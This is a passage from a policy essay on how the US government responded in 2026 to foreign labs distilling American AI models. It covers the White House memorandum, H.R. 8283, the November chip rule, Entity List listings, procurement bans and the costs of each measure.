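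Sharing information between companies makes such mistakes more serious. A start-up that loses access to Claude can move to GPT or Gemini, unless those providers have received its payment details as a warning sign. Shared prompts may also expose a customer's confidential work to another AI company.

Small developers have the most to lose if defences against distillation work perfectly. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions against labs that commit industrial-scale fraud, but argues that making American models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading labs at every other developer's expense. Cheap licences for specialised or academic models would reduce that harm, but would not help an independent researcher whose safety studies require thousands of unusual prompts, which may look much like a copier's.

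People in excluded countries have even fewer options. Wildeford and Bearman want companies to enforce regional limits more strictly by checking for signs such as the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. But many people use VPNs for privacy or to get around censorship. A Chinese student who loses access this way can use a Chinese model or find another reseller, who may charge more and can read everything the student writes.

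## What governments can do when the copying itself is lawful

Even where copying breaks nothing more than a contract, a government can act against it in four ways:

- It can forbid the act, by making it unlawful to train on another company's answers without permission.
- It can regulate the conduct around the act, such as opening accounts under false names or reselling access.
- It can restrict what a copier needs, mainly advanced chips and access to the models.
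- It can penalise the result, for example by sanctioning the copier or refusing to buy its models.

A government needs a law against distillation only if it wants to ban the practice itself. It can refuse to sell chips to a company, or to buy its software, even if the company has broken no law. The US government has not tried to ban distillation, but in 2026 it used or considered all the other approaches.

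### Why a ban would mostly bind American companies

A ban on distillation would be easiest to enforce against companies that American courts can reach, such as xAI or a start-up that uses GPT to grade its own model's answers. A lab in Beijing that already ignores Anthropic's terms could ignore the ban too. Prosecutors would also have to prove which answers went into a model's training, usually from records that only the accused developer holds.

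Sokhansanj worries that a ban could arise indirectly. The government could define distillation as trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act, or under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets. He sees a real risk that plaintiffs would then use this definition in private lawsuits. American companies would face those suits more often than Chinese companies would.

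### A memorandum without penalties

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, as Asia Times reported. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios promised that the government would tell US companies who was distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, and work with them on good defensive practice. It would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

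The memorandum states a policy but imposes no duty on any company. Officials can share warnings without having to prove anything, but a warning does nothing about copies that already exist. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI provided some of the promised information. President Trump also told the military and intelligence agencies in June to protect leading models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

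The think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memorandum also needed specific ways to hold copiers accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The government has since tightened its chip rules but has not penalised any company specifically for distillation.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would define a "model extraction attack", have officials identify the foreign companies responsible, and let the president sanction them, but it would not make distillation unlawful.

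Under that text, extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission, in order to train or improve another model, is an attack if the copier does any of the following:

- gets around access controls, identity checks or limits on location;
- uses false or unauthorised credentials;
- violates terms of service that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

The rule on terms of service makes the definition very broad. A foreign start-up that uses an honest, paid account to grade its own model's answers would be carrying out an attack. The bill covers all foreign companies, not just Chinese ones, so a Canadian start-up could face sanctions for conduct that would expose its American competitor only to a contract claim. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank that supports the bill overall, also objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of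 service (Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026)).

Officials could infer a copier's purpose without its internal records, using the volume and timing of the requests, coordination between accounts, a concentration on particular skills, or a match with another model's development schedule. MiniMax's sudden move to a new Claude model would fit this description well, but the requests of an honest company that tests several models just before launching a product might fit it too.

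A separate provision of the bill would label a foreign business a "fraudulent account network provider" if it knowingly gave people in China access to models that the developer doesn't offer there. Officials would not have to show that anyone trained a model on the answers, which is the hardest thing to prove. But the provision would also cover a reseller whose only customers were Chinese students. An exception protects services that disguise a user's location to support free expression, as long as they do nothing else the bill forbids.

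Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to assess who was responsible and then publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. But in the bill's original text, that vote covers only companies that officials identify after the first assessment. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February would therefore not lead to a vote by themselves, although the president could still impose sanctions over them.

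Just Security values the assessment because the public record does not yet show how much any particular lab relies on distillation. An official finding would let the government match its response to each company's conduct, and would be harder for China to dismiss than a competitor's complaint.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve an amended version of the bill, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The full House does not appear to have voted on it. A Senate bill with the same stated purpose went to the Banking Committee in August (PolicySoup's *S. 5252* (2026)).

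Congress is also considering milder measures. A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed amending the annual defence bill to cover collaboration against AI security risks. Their text in the Congressional Record borrows definitions from the 2015 law that exempts cybersecurity information from antitrust claims, so they probably have a similar exemption in mind. The Senate has not adopted the amendment.

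### The November chip rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, which Tang (2026) describes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Chinese companies now need licences for large amounts of computing power. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia or Iran must identify their end users. Sales of the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the government sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on.

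Whether the rule applies depends on who the customer is and how much computing it wants. Nobody has to prove that the customer copied anything, so the rule covers a Chinese lab whether or not it distilled Claude. The rule does not affect the weights of finished models, but a lab needs chips to train a student model on the answers it has collected and to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

Early signs suggest that the rule is reducing demand. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices can also fall for other reasons.

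The rule has two possible weaknesses. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Depending on how officials apply this exemption, it could help Alibaba, an online retailer that Anthropic says also ran the largest distillation campaign against Claude. The rule also relies on data centres to identify their customers. A Chinese lab could rent chips through an intermediary, much as it buys Claude's answers through a reseller.

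Tighter limits on chips can also push labs towards copying. The documents that AsiaOne described show Chinese organisations using American models' outputs partly to make up for such limits.

A law would be harder to undo than the Commerce Department's rule, which the department can withdraw without Congress. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access, according to Tang. In June, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced another bill, which would help cloud providers flag and report suspicious customers (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026)).

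### The Entity List and two Chinese labs

To put a company on the Entity List, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign-policy interests. They don't have to show that it broke American law, so they could list a company for distillation today. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that they had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October.

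In 2025 a US interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The Trump administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. American officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, which is a more serious charge than copying a competitor's product, so a distillation campaign might not be enough to get a company blacklisted either.

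The Commerce Department listed Zhipu (Z.AI) in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Since the listing, Anthropic and the three US agencies have accused the company of distilling American models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST identified one of Zhipu's models as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far.

Listing Zhipu probably did little to stop distillation because the listing only controls exports. The Commerce Department has generally not treated using software over the internet as an export if the customer never receives a copy. A listed company can therefore get a model's answers without the licence that a shipment of chips would need. Until November, similar reasoning let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu by making equipment harder to buy,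 but nobody can know how the company would have done without it.

Both cases make sanctions less of a deterrent. Suppose a distillation campaign is worth $50 million to a lab, and a listing would cost it $200 million. The threat of a listing should deter the lab only if it thinks the chance of being listed is above 25% (50 / 200). DeepSeek's experience suggests the chance may be lower than that. Zhipu is already listed, so the government would have to threaten something worse to deter it.

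H.R. 8283 would let the president impose a harsher penalty by freezing a company's American property and forbidding Americans to deal with the company. Just Security points out that this would affect payments, hosting and licences. The penalty would threaten Alibaba, which has investors and business partners in the United States, much more than a lab with few American ties.

Just Security approves of the bill making these sanctions optional, because the president could then offer not to impose them if a lab stopped copying. But the president could also trade them for something unrelated, such as a concession on tariffs, and the DeepSeek case makes this a realistic worry.

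### Refusing to buy the models

A government can also refuse to buy a model because of where it comes from, however its developer trained it. Section 1532 of last year's defence act already bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

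The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government. According to Zhou, agencies would also have to remove such models from existing systems and could not buy software built on them. The bill would make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill applies only to the Pentagon, but it also covers "derivative models", which get a substantial part of their weights or training from a restricted model, including through distillation. Zhou lists ten companies whose models the Pentagon could not use. The list includes five of the six companies that the US agencies accused of distilling American models, all but StepFun. It also includes companies the agencies did not accuse, such as Baidu and Xiaomi.

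The clause on derivative models could affect American companies more than Chinese ones. The Pentagon could not use Nvidia's Nemotron models or Thinking Machines' Inkling if officials decided that those models derive "substantially" from the Chinese models that helped to train them. To decide that, officials would have to trace which models were used in training, which is hard to do from a model's weights and may require the developer's records.

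The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the defence bill to the full Senate in June (Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026)). Neither section 1651 nor H.R. 10670 had become law by mid-October, and neither appears to have since.

Losing federal customers would cost Chinese developers little if they earn most of their money elsewhere. The larger effect may be on private companies. Zhou expects that American firms with government contracts may also avoid Chinese models in the rest of their business, because that is simpler than keeping two separate systems.

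### The House committees' report

On 20 November the House's homeland security committee and its select committee on China published the results of a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The committees had questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance.

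The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that models would be harder to replace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

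The committees also conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. This is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. The committees received classified briefings, so they may know more than they can publish, but outsiders can't check that.

Their recommendations, none of which is binding, include building an American alternative to Chinese models, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit extraction. A good American open-weight model would reduce demand for Chinese models whether or not anyone could prove that their developers had copied anything, but it would not stop Chinese labs from distilling it.

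### Talks with China

In April, the State Department sent Beijing a formal message about distillation and reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. Other governments' help matters because some resellers and data centres operate outside both the United States and China.

At the Chengdu talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft, which left some room for an agreement. China could punish the use of false accounts under its own unfair-competition law and still maintain that distillation is legitimate, but it made no commitment to do so.

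The United States issued the chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he was due to meet Xi Jinping during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action over technology before such meetings. If the rule was partly meant as leverage, a later trade deal could weaken it. The summit appears to have produced no public statement on distillation.

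### Is lawful copying impossible to govern?

Someone who doubts that governments can do anything about lawful copying could argue as follows:

1. A government can stop conduct only by making it unlawful.
2. Congress can't outlaw distillation without also outlawing much ordinary AI development.
3. The main copiers are in China, beyond the reach of American law.
4. Officials can't prove who trained on what.
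5. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

So governments can't control copying. The table compares the main instruments, which answer some of these points better than others.

| Instrument | Trigger | Whom it reaches | What officials must show | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Signs of a campaign | US agencies and companies that cooperate | Nothing | None |
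| H.R. 8283, as introduced | An extraction attack or a network of false accounts | Foreign companies and people | The purpose of the requests, or that a reseller knowingly sold forbidden access | None directly |
| Entity List | A risk to US security or foreign policy | Suppliers of the listed company | Reasonable cause | None directly |
| November chip rule | Chinese use of large amounts of computing | Chip sellers and overseas data centres | Who the customer is | None on the weights |
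| H.R. 10670 and section 1651 | A model's origin or ancestry | Federal agencies and contractors | Who made the model, or what it derives from | Limits their use in government |

The chip rule shows that a government can stop an activity without outlawing it. It was legal to rent a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there, but the United States restricted the chips.

A ban on distillation would also prohibit much ordinary AI development, which is a good reason not to pass one. But Congress could ban selling access under false identities without affecting a company that distils its own models or anyone who uses an open-weight model within its licence.

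The United States has no jurisdiction over Chinese labs, but it can make it harder for them to get things they want from the United States, including Claude's answers, Nvidia's chips and American customers. These restrictions become less effective as the labs find substitutes, such as Chinese chips, open-weight teacher models and their own training data.

Officials often can't prove how a lab trained its model, but most of these instruments don't require them to. The chip rule depends only on the customer's identity, and a listing requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction. The lower standard of proof makes it easier for governments to act, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

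Governments cannot recall published weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy on a private computer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks reposted by Slashdot, that it is ultimately impossible to ban China's open-source models. No American purchasing rule would have prevented the breaches of several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

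Governments can make future copying slower and more expensive, but they can do little about copies already made. The delay may still be worthwhile, unless the measures do more harm than good.

### The costs of acting

Several of these measures could harm open models. Just Security notes that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The reach of such sanctions is also unclear. The emergency-powers law behind them does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 American judges relied on this exception to block restrictions on TikTok. No court seems to have decided whether a model's weights count as such materials. If the sanctions applied, American companies could lose cheap models before anyone had built the alternative that the House committees want.

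Weak attribution is a problem mainly for measures that name a company as a copier. The September advisory listed American models that did not exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. A published list of attackers could contain similar mistakes, and H.R. 8283 as introduced gives companies no way to contest a listing before publication. Officials could reduce this risk by giving the company a summary of the evidence and time to reply. A purchasing ban based on the location of a developer's headquarters avoids the problem because the location is usually easy to establish.

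China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in November both governments suspended these measures for a year. Wider use of the Entity List could provoke similarly damaging retaliation, although distillation did not cause that dispute. China could also restrict foreign access to its best open-weight models, which would hurt the American start-ups that depend on them.

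The bill could also protect the leading labs from ordinary competition. Under H.R. 8283's original definition, a lab's terms of service help determine what counts as an attack, so the lab could widen the scope of government sanctions by changing those terms. If the lab forbade its customers to train any model, a foreign customer could face sanctions over a model that doesn't compete with the lab's own.

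Congress could avoid this by deleting the part of the definition that relies on terms of service. The bill would still cover false credentials and attempts to bypass access controls, where Sokhansanj wants policy to focus. It would therefore apply to the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, which used fraudulent accounts, while a dispute with an honest foreign customer would remain a contract matter.
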